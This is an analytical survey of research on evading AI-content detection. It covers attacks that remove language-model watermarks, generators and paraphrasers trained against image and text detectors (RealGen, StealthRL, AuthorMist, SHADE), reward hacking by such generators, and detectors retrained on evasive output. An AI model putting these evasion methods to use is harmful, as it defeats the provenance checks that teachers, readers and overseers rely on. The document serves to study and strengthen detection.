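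The proof follows a random walk. The attacker makes a change, keeps it if the judge finds no loss of quality, and repeats. After enough steps, the text is close to a random draw from all the good answers, whatever text the walk began with. A watermark test with a low false positive rate flags very few texts that were written independently of the key, so it almost certainly doesn't flag the final text. Zhang and colleagues also ran the attack on three language-model watermarks, including Kirchenbauer's, and removed all of them with only minor damage to quality.

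This is consistent with Christ, Gunn and Zamir. The attacker never finds out whether the original had a watermark, or at which step it disappeared, so the walk gives no score that could be used to train a model to avoid watermarks. The attacker also has to repeat the walk for every text, which takes far more computation than asking a model for an answer.

The assumptions are easier to accept for some texts than others. Small changes can probably turn one good product description into almost any other, but it is less clear that they can do this for a long proof or a tightly rhymed poem. If the judge misses gradual damage, the text would deteriorate, which is another case of over-optimisation. Zhang and colleagues expect the assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve. That seems right at least for the judge, since comparing two answers is usually easier than writing one.

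Even a successful attack removes only the watermark. If a language model makes the small changes, the result is still AI text and may have that model's habits of style, a different signature that ordinary detectors can look for.

### When another model learns the watermark

Marked text can end up in the training data of other models. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that models trained to imitate watermarked ones could learn to write text that passes the key holder's test, using ordinary sampling and no key. Watermarks that distort the text less took much more data to learn. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) used the traces that marked text leaves in a model as evidence of where its training data came from. For a model with open weights, the researchers could tell with high confidence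 that it had trained on marked text even when only 5% of the training text was marked.

A student model can learn a watermark without learning its secret key, by learning which tokens tend to follow contexts it has seen many times. If the window is one token long and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are only 50,000 contexts, and the common ones recur constantly. A four-token window allows about 6 × 10^18 contexts, so a student can learn the rule only for frequent phrases. In Christ, Gunn and Zamir's scheme, the seeds practically never recur, so a student could reproduce the watermark only by copying passages.

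Once a student has learned a watermark, though, keeping the key secret no longer protects it. The pattern is part of the model's probabilities, so by Cao and Vempala's argument, further next-token training on ordinary text should remove it even if nobody knows it is there. Gu and colleagues found that fine-tuning the students on normal text removed the watermark.

### Opening the detector to the public

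Christ, Gunn and Zamir's guarantee holds against outsiders who can query the model, but not against those who can also query the key holder's test. A public detection service keeps the key secret but reveals the score, as commercial detectors do. Yes-or-no verdicts also work as a score when averaged over many samples. With access to the service, someone could train a rewriting model to remove the watermark and check when it was gone, which Zhang and colleagues' attacker can't do. Forgers could also use the service to check whether a faked text passes as the model's work.

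*Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2023) addresses forgery with a private key for adding the watermark and a public key for checking it. Only the developer can mark a text, but anyone can verify one. As a result, outsiders can now detect the watermark and use its score to train against it.

Companies have been more cautious about giving the public detectors for text than for other media. Google opened its SynthID Detector to everyone on October 7, 2026, for images, video and audio (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*). The detector bars bulk queries (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*), which makes it harder to collect enough scores for training. OpenAI offers public checks for images and audio but is initially limiting its text detector to researchers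 (*Our approach to EU text provenance rules*). Anthropic said in August that it would soon offer a detection service for text, but in late November most people still couldn't test for Claude's watermark (Stellman, 2026, *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*).

Restricting access protects the watermark but also keeps the test from teachers and readers who might want to use it. The restriction may not last. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* notes that the EU code of practice the company signed requires it to help third parties detect its marks. Each new group with access to the scores could also train against them.

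## Experiments with images: discriminators and detectors as training signals

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains its generator to fool a discriminator, but other classifiers could still recognise GAN images easily. In 2020, StyleGAN2 was the leading generator of faces, and people struggled to tell its portraits from photographs. Jung and Keuper (2020), in *Spectral Distribution Aware Image Generation*, separated the two with about 99% accuracy using logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, and only a list of numbers describing how much coarse and fine detail each picture contained. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that a GAN ends up matching the real distribution if its discriminator is perfect, but StyleGAN2's discriminator had evidently missed a simple difference.

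### Fine detail as a signature

Any greyscale image is a sum of brightness waves, from gradual changes across the whole picture to patterns that alternate from one pixel to the next. The Fourier transform calculates the strength of each wave, and squaring the strengths gives the power spectrum. Averaging the spectrum over all directions reduces it to a single curve of power against frequency. In photographs this curve falls steeply, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness.

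GAN images often had the wrong amount of power at high frequencies. A typical generator starts from a small grid of numbers and repeatedly doubles its width and height, a step called upsampling. One common method inserts zeros between the values, and the next layer's filters then fill the gaps. It turns a uniform row of brightness values, 1, 1, 1, 1, into 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. The result is a constant 0.5 plus a wave alternating between +0.5 and −0.5, so a row with no detail now has a strong wave at the highest frequency the grid can hold. In general, zero insertion copies the low-frequency part of the spectrum into the high frequencies. Unless the filters remove the copy, the picture has a faint checkerboard pattern.

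Other methods repeat the neighbouring value (nearest-neighbour upsampling) or average the values on either side (bilinear upsampling). Both keep the uniform row uniform but make fine detail harder to produce.

Schwarz, Liao and Geiger (2021), in *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models*, tested whether a generator's filters can correct these errors. They trained a generator without a discriminator to reproduce ten images, using a pixel-by-pixel loss. With zero insertion, the excess at the highest frequency remained because this loss hardly penalises weak waves. When they added a loss on the logarithm of the spectrum, which penalises doubling the power of a weak wave as much as doubling that of a strong one, the filters removed the excess. The added loss helped less with bilinear upsampling, which suggests that restoring missing detail is harder than removing surplus detail.

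### Why the discriminator missed it

Schwarz and colleagues tested whether discriminators can detect high frequencies by removing the generator and letting a discriminator's gradient adjust the pixels of ten images directly. On artificial images with equally strong waves at a low and a high frequency, the discriminator corrected both at about the same speed. It failed to correct weak waves, whatever their frequency. Since nearly all high-frequency waves in photographs are weak, a discriminator trained on photographs gives poor guidance at high frequencies.

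Discriminators also shrink the image in stages as they process it, and this distorted the gradient. Every discriminator that shrank the image left visible errors in the ten images, while a plain network without shrinking recovered them better.

The size of a discriminator is therefore a poor guide to what it will detect. A large convolutional network can miss a difference that a logistic regression with a few dozen parameters finds when given the image's spectrum. Cao and Vempala's theorem about language models covers every distinguisher up to a given size, but a GAN's generator trains against only one.

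### Training on the spectrum itself

Developers can add the spectrum to the training signal if the discriminator overlooks it. Ricard Durall, Margret Keuper and Janis Keuper tried this in 2020 by penalizing any generated image whose power curve differed from the average curve of real photographs. Jung and Margret Keuper objected that photographs differ widely from one another. Even among portraits, they found two distinct groups, one with much more power at the highest frequencies. A generator that gave every image the average curve would produce pictures that were suspiciously alike.

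They proposed a second discriminator that receives only the power curve. It is a logistic regression with 47 parameters for images 64 pixels wide, and the generator trains on the average of the two discriminators' losses. The table shows how accurately detectors could then identify images from DCGAN, an early and simple GAN, trained on photographs of faces. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Image width | Training | Spectral detector, old | Spectral detector, retrained | General image detector |
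|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 pixels | Ordinary | 89% | 89% | 81% |
| | Penalty | 51% | 79% | 67% |
| | Second discriminator | 50% | 59% | 66% |
| 128 pixels | Ordinary | 99% | 99% | 82% |
| | Penalty | 51% | 98% | 87% |
| | Second discriminator | 51% | 66% | 81% |
| 256 pixels | Ordinary | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| | Penalty | 50% | 100% | 99% |
| | Second discriminator | 50% | 89% | 85% |

The old detector, trained on the ordinary GAN's images, did no better than guessing against either method. But when Jung and Keuper retrained it on the new images, it identified the penalised ones at 256 pixels with 100% accuracy, so the old detector's failure didn't show that the signature was gone. The second discriminator did much better than the penalty. At 64 pixels, it came close to removing the signature for this class of detector, though at 256 pixels it mostly displaced the signature.

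The 256-pixel result is surprising because even the type of classifier the generator trained against could still distinguish its images from real ones. A retrained logistic regression on the power curve, the same kind of model as the second discriminator, was 93% accurate. The most likely explanation is that training stopped well short of equilibrium.

The second discriminator improved DCGAN's spectra with little loss of image quality, but the penalty reduced quality much more. Image quality is usually measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features that an image-recognition network extracts from generated and real images. Lower is better. At 64 pixels, DCGAN's FID rose from 15.3 to 15.6 with the second discriminator and to 29.9 with the penalty.

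The method did less well on stronger generators. Schwarz and colleagues added a spectral discriminator to trained StyleGAN2 models and tested the results with a new spectral classifier each time. On pictures of dogs, the classifier's accuracy fell from 92% to 66%, but the FID worsened from 7.4 to 12.1. On faces 1,024 pixels wide, the FID barely changed, and accuracy fell only from 99% to 94%. Each figure rests on only 200 test images, so differences of a few points mean little. Schwarz and colleagues concluded that generated images were still straightforward to classify by their spectra alone, which is fair for the faces but exaggerated for the dogs.

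Part of the difficulty is that a power curve omits most of the information in an image, so very different images can have the same curve. In the ten-image test, adding the spectral discriminator improved the spectra but made the images visibly worse.

### Changing one layer instead

Chandrasegaran, Tran and Cheung (2021), in *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection*, obtained realistic high frequencies without any spectral loss. They kept each GAN's discriminator and training objective and replaced only the last upsampling step. The high-frequency excess appeared in every setup with zero insertion but disappeared in 22 of 24 setups with nearest-neighbour or bilinear upsampling. An existing detector that uses three numbers from the high-frequency end of the spectrum caught between 68% and nearly 100% of the zero-insertion images, depending on the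 setup, and fewer than 1% of the others.

They also examined the code for the 2020 penalty and found that it supplied no gradient from the spectrum. It only made the generator's overall loss larger or smaller, so it gave no direction for changing the images. The same code used nearest-neighbour upsampling in the last step, and Chandrasegaran and colleagues showed that this alone was enough to produce the improved spectra. The improvement that seemed to come from training against a signature therefore probably came from the change in architecture. If Jung and Keuper ran the same code for the penalty rows in the table as for their stability tests, those rows may not be a fair test of the idea.

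The one-layer fix looks less complete under a stricter test. The three-number detector had learned only from images made with the original upsampling, so it failed much as the old detector in the table did. Schwarz and colleagues trained new spectral classifiers on a GAN that used nearest-neighbour upsampling, which were still 72% accurate on faces and 88% on cats. StyleGAN2 uses bilinear upsampling, and its images were among the easiest to identify. Changing the upsampling can remove the spike at the end of the curve without making the rest of the curve match that of real images.

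### What diffusion models changed

Developers then largely replaced GANs, and the new generators had different signatures. *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) traces the move to diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into an image by removing the noise in steps. Their basic training compares each step with a known answer, so it needs no discriminator. Latent diffusion models remove noise from a compressed version of the image, which a decoder then expands into pixels. Flow matching, a newer method, learns a more direct path from noise to image and needs fewer steps.

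Detectors built for one generator often fail on another. In *Where Detectors Fail*, Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026) trained a standard image network as a detector on images from the diffusion model Stable Diffusion 1.4. It was 99.8% accurate on that model's images, but only 51% accurate on images from ADM, another diffusion model, and 50% on images from BigGAN. None of these generators had been trained against the detector. So when an old detector fails on a new generator, that is not evidence that the new images are closer to photographs.

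Diffusion models also had faults that anyone could see. *RealGen* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) mentions overly smooth skin and an oily sheen on faces. It attributes some of the problem to training on human preferences, since people choosing between pictures often prefer an attractive one to a realistic one. It proposes rewarding the generator for passing AI-image detectors instead.

### RealGen

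In RealGen, a small language model rewrites the user's prompt, and FLUX.1-dev, an open diffusion model, generates the image. Both models first learn from examples. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty then trains them one at a time, first the language model and then the image model, while the other stays fixed.

The reward combines two detectors with a measure of how well the image fits the prompt. One detector, Forensic-Chat, is a vision-language model that checks for visible faults, such as greasy skin, malformed hands or unnatural background blur. The other, OmniAID, checks for traces that people can't see, including irregular frequencies and noise. The prompt writer learned to specify imperfections and add phrases such as "shot on iPhone".

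Ye and colleagues tested the results on 1,000 prompts based on real photographs. They also used Effort, a detector not used in training. The detector scores in the table are average probabilities that an image is real, so higher scores mean more human-like images. In the contests, GPT-5 compared a generated image with a real photograph for the same prompt and chose the more realistic one.

| | FLUX.1-dev | RealGen without prompt writer | Full RealGen |
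|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic-Chat (rewarded) | 40.9 | 70.6 | 80.8 |
| OmniAID (rewarded) | 21.3 | 37.9 | 47.2 |
| Effort (held out) | 14.9 | 31.7 | 38.4 |
| Wins against photographs | 12.6% | 43.4% | 50.2% |

The gain carried over to Effort, the held-out detector, whose score rose by 23.5 points, nearly as much as the 25.9 points on OmniAID. That would be unlikely if the generator had only learned the quirks of the detectors used to reward it. However, Effort isn't fully independent of those detectors. Zhiyuan Yan co-wrote Effort, Forensic-Chat and RealGen, so the detectors may share assumptions or training data.

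The 50.2% win rate doesn't show that the images have become indistinguishable from photographs, because GPT-5 chose which picture looked more realistic, not which one was AI-made. Suppose half the prompts were portraits and half were landscapes, and GPT-5 chose the generated image for every portrait and the photograph for every landscape. The win rate would be 50%, but anyone who knew this pattern could identify every generated image from GPT-5's choices.

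A judge can also reach parity while a detector still rates the images as more likely fake, because the two respond to different properties. GPT-5 mostly judges what a picture shows, such as skin, lighting and hands. Effort can use faint statistical traces that don't affect how realistic a picture looks. The results suggest that training removed much of what a viewer would notice and less of what a forensic detector measures. OmniAID's average score is consistent with this, since it stayed below 50 even though the generator was trained to raise it.

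But Effort's 38.4 is hard to interpret without its average score on real photographs, which Ye and colleagues don't give in their main comparison. The remaining gap would be large if photographs average 95, but small if they average 45. Effort's scores also follow realism only loosely. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 won 33.7% of its contests with photographs and scored 5.7 on Effort, while FLUX-Pro won only 18.2% and scored 20.9. A low score may partly reflect how closely a generator's images resemble those Effort was trained on.

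Ye and colleagues also trained FLUX.1-dev using two popular models of human preference, PickScore and HPSv2.1, as rewards. These raised its win rate against photographs, as judged by GPT-5, to 23.0% and 19.1% respectively. But they lowered its score on Effort from 14.9 to 12.8 and 11.5, which means the images became slightly easier for Effort to identify. The detector reward improved both the win rate and the Effort score.

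### Retraining the detector on images that fool it

As Jung and Keuper's experiment shows, a stricter test of RealGen would be to train a new detector on its images and see how well that detector performs. Two projects from 2026 do something similar, but they use evasive images to improve detectors rather than to test a generator.

Cao and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 to fool a detector, using gradients passed back from the detector to the generator. They then trained the detector further on a mixture that included the resulting images. The detector's average accuracy over seven collections of real and AI images rose from 63.5% to 78.1%. More data alone doesn't explain the increase. On five of the collections, extra images from the unmodified generator raised accuracy by 4.6 points, while images from the generator trained to fool the detector raised it by 13.1 points.

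The evasive images evidently still differed from photographs in a way the detector could learn, because labelling them as fake would otherwise have taught it nothing useful. Other generators evidently shared this difference, since a second detector trained in this way also got better at detecting GAN images. Repeating the whole procedure improved the first detector by another 1.3 points, and a third round added only 0.7. Cao and colleagues take this to mean that the first round had already exposed most of the detector's weaknesses.

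*SPARED* (Bao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) improved a detector by training it and an image editor against each other over several rounds. The editor alters real photographs, and the detector, a vision-language model, has to tell each edited version from its original. The pairs have nearly the same content and resolution, so the detector can't rely on irrelevant differences between two collections of pictures. Over three rounds of detector training, its accuracy on a separate benchmark rose from 72.1% to 76.0% and then 79.5%. The later rounds used images from an editor trained against the previous version of the detector. Even the final detector wrongly flagged about 30% of real photographs, which would be far too many for most practical purposes.

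Both projects had to stop the generator from fooling the detector without doing its task. An image editor that leaves a photograph almost untouched will fool any detector, and one that turns it into noise may too. Bao and colleagues therefore rewarded an edit only if it passed another model's check that it followed the instructions. Cao and colleagues penalised images that departed too far from what the original generator would have produced. Without this penalty, image quality fell and the images matched their prompts less well.

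### Reward hacking in image models

Easy wins of this kind are a form of over-optimisation that researchers on image models usually call reward hacking. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) reports that in image models the reward typically keeps rising late in training while colours become oversaturated and visible faults appear. Another survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), partly attributes reward hacking to rewards that stay fixed while the generator keeps learning, and lists reduced variety among the symptoms. RealGen is exposed to both problems because its two detectors were fixed and scored one image at a time.

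Most of the direct evidence concerns models of human preference. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained one image model on several rewards. Each reward rose, but the pictures had duplicated limbs, distorted tennis rackets and, in one case, a human body merged with a bear's head. The preference model HPS was little better than chance at detecting such faults. Given 202 pairs of images, one with visible faults and one without, it scored the faultless image higher in only 53% of them.

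Hong and colleagues then built an additional reward by using about 200 example images to refine the instructions to a vision-language model until it could recognise these faults. This is in effect a small detector of AI artefacts. Adding it to HPS raised the realism score on a standard benchmark from 0.45 to 0.58, though the aesthetics score fell from 0.61 to 0.55. The result supports Ye and colleagues' view that detectors can supply information about realism that preference models lack.

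Rewards can also be too sensitive to fine detail. According to *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026), following a reward model's gradient tends to fill an image with high-frequency noise, because tiny high-frequency changes can raise the score sharply. GAN discriminators, by contrast, gave too little guidance about faint detail. Both problems leave unrealistic high frequencies in the generated images, which a detector that examines the spectrum could use.

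Giving the generator more information than a single score can make a reward harder to exploit. *UniGenDet* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trained a generator so that its internal features resembled those that a detector computes for real photographs. Together with an earlier stage of joint training, this lowered the FID from 22.9 to 17.5. The drop is evidence of more realistic images, but FID depends on the features of one network, and StyleGAN2 showed that a generator can have an excellent FID and still be easy to detect.

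Another remedy is to keep retraining the reward, as a GAN does. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the reward model to distinguish the generator's images from high-quality reference images. In one version, they updated the reward model whenever the generator's images scored higher on average than the references. Another version used features from DINO, a general-purpose vision network. In 72.4% of comparisons, people preferred the aesthetics of that version's images to those of the original generator's.

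However, Mao and colleagues generated the reference images with Qwen-Image, another AI model, rather than using photographs. A generator that succeeded completely at this training would produce images indistinguishable from Qwen-Image's, and Effort gave Qwen-Image's images an average score of only 17.1 in Ye and colleagues' tests.

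## Experiments with text: training language models against detectors

Researchers have trained language models, like image generators, against either a fixed detector or one that keeps learning. A student or spammer would realistically face a fixed detector, since they can query a commercial service but can't retrain it. Later experiments followed the approach of Nicks and colleagues, who also tested each model with detectors it hadn't trained against.

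### Training against one fixed detector

Nicks and colleagues gave Llama-2 the first few words of a web page and had it write two continuations. A detector scored both, and training made the model more likely to write continuations like the one rated more human. This method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), optimises the same objective as ordinary reinforcement learning, reward minus a KL penalty, but needs only the comparisons. Using the detector's scores directly as rewards worked much worse.

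Training against RoBERTa-large lowered that detector's AUROC from 0.84 to 0.63, while the model's perplexity on human web pages rose from 8.7 to 9.0. A perplexity of 9 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among nine equally likely ones. Nicks and colleagues use perplexity to check whether training has damaged the model, and by that measure it did little damage.

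The small rise in perplexity also means that the model moved slightly further from human web text, as measured by KL divergence, while becoming harder for RoBERTa-large to detect. Perplexity is the exponential of the next-token loss, and a higher loss on human text means a larger KL divergence between human text and the model. The corrections in Cao and Vempala's boosting lemma, by contrast, always lower this divergence.

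Nicks and colleagues repeated the experiment with five other open detectors. Log probability measures how probable each word is under Llama-2, and log rank measures how high each word ranks among Llama-2's likely next words. DetectLLM rewords the text, as DetectGPT does, but tracks the change in log rank. In the table, each row is a model trained against the detector marked in bold, and each column gives one detector's AUROC on all the models.

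| Trained against | RoBERTa-large | RoBERTa-base | Log probability | Log rank | DetectGPT | DetectLLM | *Perplexity* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 8.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | **0.63** | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 9.0 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.68 | **0.53** | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 8.9 |
| Log probability | 0.86 | 0.78 | **0.32** | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 9.0 |
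| Log rank | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.55 | **0.61** | 0.81 | 0.84 | 9.7 |
| DetectGPT | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.59 | **0.47** | 0.54 | 9.5 |
| DetectLLM | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.55 | **0.61** | 9.5 |

Evasion carries over best between detectors that work alike. Training against DetectGPT also defeated DetectLLM, but it made both RoBERTa detectors slightly better at detection. Log rank is a partial exception. Training against it evaded the RoBERTa detectors at least as well as training against them directly, but had no effect on DetectGPT or DetectLLM.

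The log-probability detector's AUROC fell furthest, from 0.69 to 0.32, but the median across the six detectors fell only from 0.80 on the untrained Llama-2 to 0.74 on the trained one. Reversing the log-probability detector's scores turns 0.32 into 0.68, so it could still distinguish Llama-2's text from human text almost as well as before training. The model's text had gone from being more predictable than human text to being less predictable.

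In every row, at least one detector has an AUROC of 0.83 or more, compared with 0.84 for the best detector on the untrained model. All six training runs therefore changed the signature without removing it. Someone who ran all six detectors and knew which one to trust could have detected the trained models' output about as well as the untrained model's, but in practice examiners are not told which detector a model was trained to fool.

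The results for commercial detectors are worse for the examiner. Originality was nearly perfect on the untrained model, with an AUROC of 0.99. On the model trained against RoBERTa-large it fell to 0.69, although that training never used Originality's scores. Nicks and colleagues find this unsurprising because Originality also uses a RoBERTa-like classifier. No other detector they tried on that model did better than 0.83, so a difference that had been almost unmistakable became much harder to find. (GPTZero and Winston, two other commercial detectors, had AUROCs of only 0.57 and 0.53 on untrained Llama-2, so this base model nearly passed both without any such training.)

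Evasion also carried over to kinds of writing the training hadn't targeted. Nicks and colleagues trained a chat version of Llama-2 on general instructions, using ChatGPT's answers scored by RoBERTa-large, and the detector's AUROC on the model's essays fell from 0.83 to 0.43. In their creative writing experiment with the Originality detector, a second round of training lowered its AUROC from 0.85 to 0.71 and the share of AI text it caught at a 1% false positive rate from 32% to 23%.

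Nicks and colleagues suggest that a detector is strong if it is hard to train against. They also suggest that models trained against strong detectors are the best at evading other detectors, because strong detectors rely on features that other accurate detectors share. This is plausible, and the log-probability detector fits it well, but the evidence comes from a handful of models, and Nicks and colleagues exclude the one trained against DetectGPT as an outlier.

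They advise educators and policymakers to stop relying on detectors of machine text. The advice seems right for anyone who uses a single detector with publicly available scores. But it is based on how easily each detector fails, and the table is also evidence that some other detector can usually still find a difference.

### Scores that reverse

Training against a detector can even make a model easier to detect with that same detector. Before training, Winston's AUROC on Llama-2 was 0.53, close to guessing. Training against Winston lowered it to 0.20, which is 0.80 with the scores reversed, so the model had acquired a signature that Winston couldn't detect before.

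In *StealthRL*, Ranganath and Ramesh (2026) obtained the same effect on a larger scale. They trained a model to paraphrase AI text, rewarding it for a low combined score from RoBERTa-large and Fast-DetectGPT, a faster variant of DetectGPT. A much smaller part of the reward was for staying close to the original meaning. They then tested about 15,000 human and 15,000 AI texts with these detectors and two not used in training: Binoculars, which compares how predictable a text is to two language models, and MAGE, a neural classifier.

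| Detector | AUROC, original AI text | AUROC, paraphrased | Caught at 1% false positives, original | Caught, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 0.81 | 0.69 | 20% | 0.2% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.66 | 0.09 | 39% | 0.2% |
| Binoculars (held out) | 0.71 | 0.06 | 37% | 0.2% |
| MAGE (held out) | 0.98 | 0.89 | 84% | 9% |

Measured by catch rate, the detectors failed almost completely, including the two not used in training. Ranganath and Ramesh mistakenly describe Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT as "close to random chance", but Binoculars' AUROC of 0.06 is far below the 0.5 expected by chance. Reversing its scores would give an AUROC of about 0.94, well above its 0.71 on the original AI text.

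Their average AUROC over the four detectors, 0.43, has the same problem. It is close to chance (0.5) only because scores below 0.5 offset scores above it. Reversing the two low scores gives an average of 0.86, compared with 0.79 before paraphrasing. Someone who knew about the reversal could separate the paraphrases from human text more reliably than they could separate the original AI text from it. The training shifted the signature, and two of the four detectors still measured it but scored it in the wrong direction.

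The likely cause is the same overshoot as in the example of the overused word. Fast-DetectGPT treats predictable wording as a sign of AI text, so a model trained against it learns to write less predictably and is not rewarded for stopping at the human level. The text's perplexity, as measured by GPT-2, rose from 27 to 149.

In *AuthorMist*, David and Gervais (2025) trained six paraphrasers, each against a different detector, to rewrite AI text so that it scores as human, much as commercial "humanizers" do. OpenAI's RoBERTa detector had an AUROC of 0.62 on the original AI texts. This rose to between 0.77 and 0.98 on the paraphrasers' output, even for the paraphraser trained against that detector.

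David and Gervais nevertheless report a success rate of about 96% for that paraphraser, because the detector scored that share of its texts as human. But at the same threshold, the detector had scored all the original AI texts as human, so there was no detection to evade. With a threshold suited to these texts, the detector would have been more useful after the paraphrasing than before it.

The most effective paraphraser in the study was trained against Originality. It lowered the AUROC of both Originality and GPTZero from 1.00 to about 0.8, which is progress against two strong detectors. Its average of 0.49 across all six detectors is less meaningful, because scores of 0.07 and 0.13 on two of them pull it down.

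A detector could guard against reversal by flagging text that is suspiciously unpredictable as well as text that is suspiciously predictable. It would have to divide its permitted false positives between the two ends of its scale, and the number of paraphrases it would then catch can't be determined from an AUROC. Developers could also train against the new rule, but the rule would penalize overshooting, which a one-sided detector doesn't do.

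### What evasion does to the writing

When Nicks and colleagues loosened the KL penalty in training against GPTZero, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.16 to 0.14 and then to 0.06, while perplexity on human text rose from 9.5 to 10.0 and then to 29.8. The model with a perplexity of 29.8 is the one whose neuroscience abstract drifted to Singapore. The tightest setting therefore achieved nearly all the evasion, and the model became incoherent in gaining the rest. The AUROC of 0.16 is hard to reconcile with their comparison of commercial detectors, which reports 0.57 for GPTZero on a model trained against it with the same perplexity. Whichever figure is right, the samples clearly show the loss of coherence.

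Over-optimisation can also be less obvious. In *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab*, Tommasel and Rodriguez (2026) describe SHADE, their entry in a contest to generate text that unseen detectors would take for human. They trained a small Llama model against a smaller version of one of the previous year's best detectors. On 66 test prompts, the share of texts that this detector classified as human rose from 1.5% to 98.5%. However, the system made up to ten attempts at each prompt and used the same detector to choose among them. With a single attempt, the share was 59.1%.

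The texts shrank from an average of 551 words to 374, and their sentences became easier to read. Repeated three-word sequences became more than twice as common. The ratio of different words to total words fell from 0.48 to 0.41. Shorter texts normally have a higher ratio because words repeat more as a text goes on, so the vocabulary narrowed more than this drop indicates.

In the contest, SHADE's two versions ranked only sixth and seventh. Tommasel and Rodriguez conclude that the model may have learned patterns that exploit their particular detector, not general properties of human writing. This looks like displacement again, and the short, repetitive text might itself be a new sign of AI writing. We can't tell from their figures, which compare the trained model with the untrained one, not with human writing.

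Another unhelpful way for paraphrasers to avoid detection is to change what the text says. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how much this contributes in *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization*. Ordinary paraphrasing got 3% of AI texts past the MAGE detector at its standard threshold. Training a paraphraser purely for evasion raised this to 89.5%. When they also required a minimum average similarity to the originals, the rate fell to 72.5%, so about a fifth of the unrestricted model's success depended on departing further from the source.

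Many of Ranganath and Ramesh's paraphrases evaded detection but strayed far from the meaning of the originals. The researchers used a language model to estimate whether each paraphrase and its original implied one another. The average score was 0.32, compared with 0.97 for ordinary paraphrases. Another model rated the quality of the writing at 2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for ordinary paraphrases.

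### Writing style as a second signature

Detectors that measure an author's style have been much harder to defeat. Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025), in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, repeated Nicks and colleagues' training on three open chat models and tested the models' Reddit comments. Their style detector uses a network trained to recognise whether two texts have the same author, whatever the topic. It compares each comment with 100 examples from the model before it was trained to evade detection.

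Training against Fast-DetectGPT lowered that detector's AUROC from 0.65 to 0.35, but reversing its scores gives 0.65 again. The style detector's AUROC only fell from 0.97 to 0.96. It was also 0.96 after training against the style detector itself, so that training left the signature in place.

The 100 examples are a large advantage, since a teacher rarely knows which model a student used. But they don't fully explain the result, because a control detector that had the same examples but compared texts by meaning instead of style had an AUROC of only 0.66 on the model trained against Fast-DetectGPT.

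Some tools do change the style, but they can also make the text easier for other detectors to identify. TinyStyler, which rewrites text to match a given author, lowered the style detector's AUROC from 0.98 to 0.87 but raised that of Binoculars from 0.79 to 0.92.

Rivera Soto and colleagues think a generic "human" score is the wrong training target because no single human style exists. They built a paraphraser that imitates a particular person from 16 samples of that person's writing. They also replaced the ready-made detector with one trained to recognise this paraphraser's output, then trained the paraphraser against it. One of its paraphrases begins "Lol yea it was killing me" where the chat model had written "I know, right? The suspense was killing me!"

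On single comments, this paraphraser evaded every detector tested, including the style detector. But when the detectors analyzed several documents together, the AI and human texts became distinguishable again, as Chakraborty and colleagues' theorem predicts.

### Retraining the detector

Rivera Soto and colleagues trained their new detector only once. In *RADAR*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2023) alternated between training a paraphraser and training a detector. The paraphraser learns to rewrite AI text so that the detector scores it as human. The detector then learns from human texts, the original AI texts and the latest paraphrases.

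Even after training against the detector, the paraphraser produced text that was easier for it to identify than the original AI text. Averaged over eight language models and four collections of text, the detector's AUROC was 0.86 on the original AI text and 0.92 on the paraphrases. It also reached 0.86 on paraphrases by GPT-3.5, which had no part in the training, so it had learned more than the patterns of one paraphraser.

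The fixed detectors behaved much as they did in Ranganath and Ramesh's experiment. On the paraphraser's output, AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.20 for the log-probability detector and from 0.87 to 0.16 for DetectGPT, so both would still have worked if their scores were reversed. For a detector based on entropy, which measures how uncertain a language model is about each next word, AUROC rose from 0.47, close to chance, to 0.82. Anyone who had tested only the log-probability detector and DetectGPT might have concluded that the signature was gone.

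Hu and colleagues designed their procedure to produce a good detector. They stop training when the detector stops improving on a separate set of texts, and they keep the best version of it. Their result is strong evidence that a detector can learn from evasive text, as Cao and colleagues found with images. It is weaker evidence that a paraphraser could never catch up, because nobody kept training this one just to make it better at evading detection.

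### Imitating reference answers

Developers who want a model to write more like people can use the same contest to train the generator. The simplest version has no separate detector. In self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which Zixiang Chen and colleagues proposed in 2024, the model writes answers to prompts that already have reference answers. Training then raises the probability of each reference answer relative to that of the model's answer. The updated model writes the answers for the next round.

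Each round thus trains on the difference between the reference answers and the model's current answers. In theory, the process converges only when the two have the same distribution, because no consistent difference then remains to learn from. The outcome therefore depends on where the reference answers come from. In Chen and colleagues' main experiment they came from ChatGPT, so even a perfect result would have copied the distinctive patterns of another model's writing.

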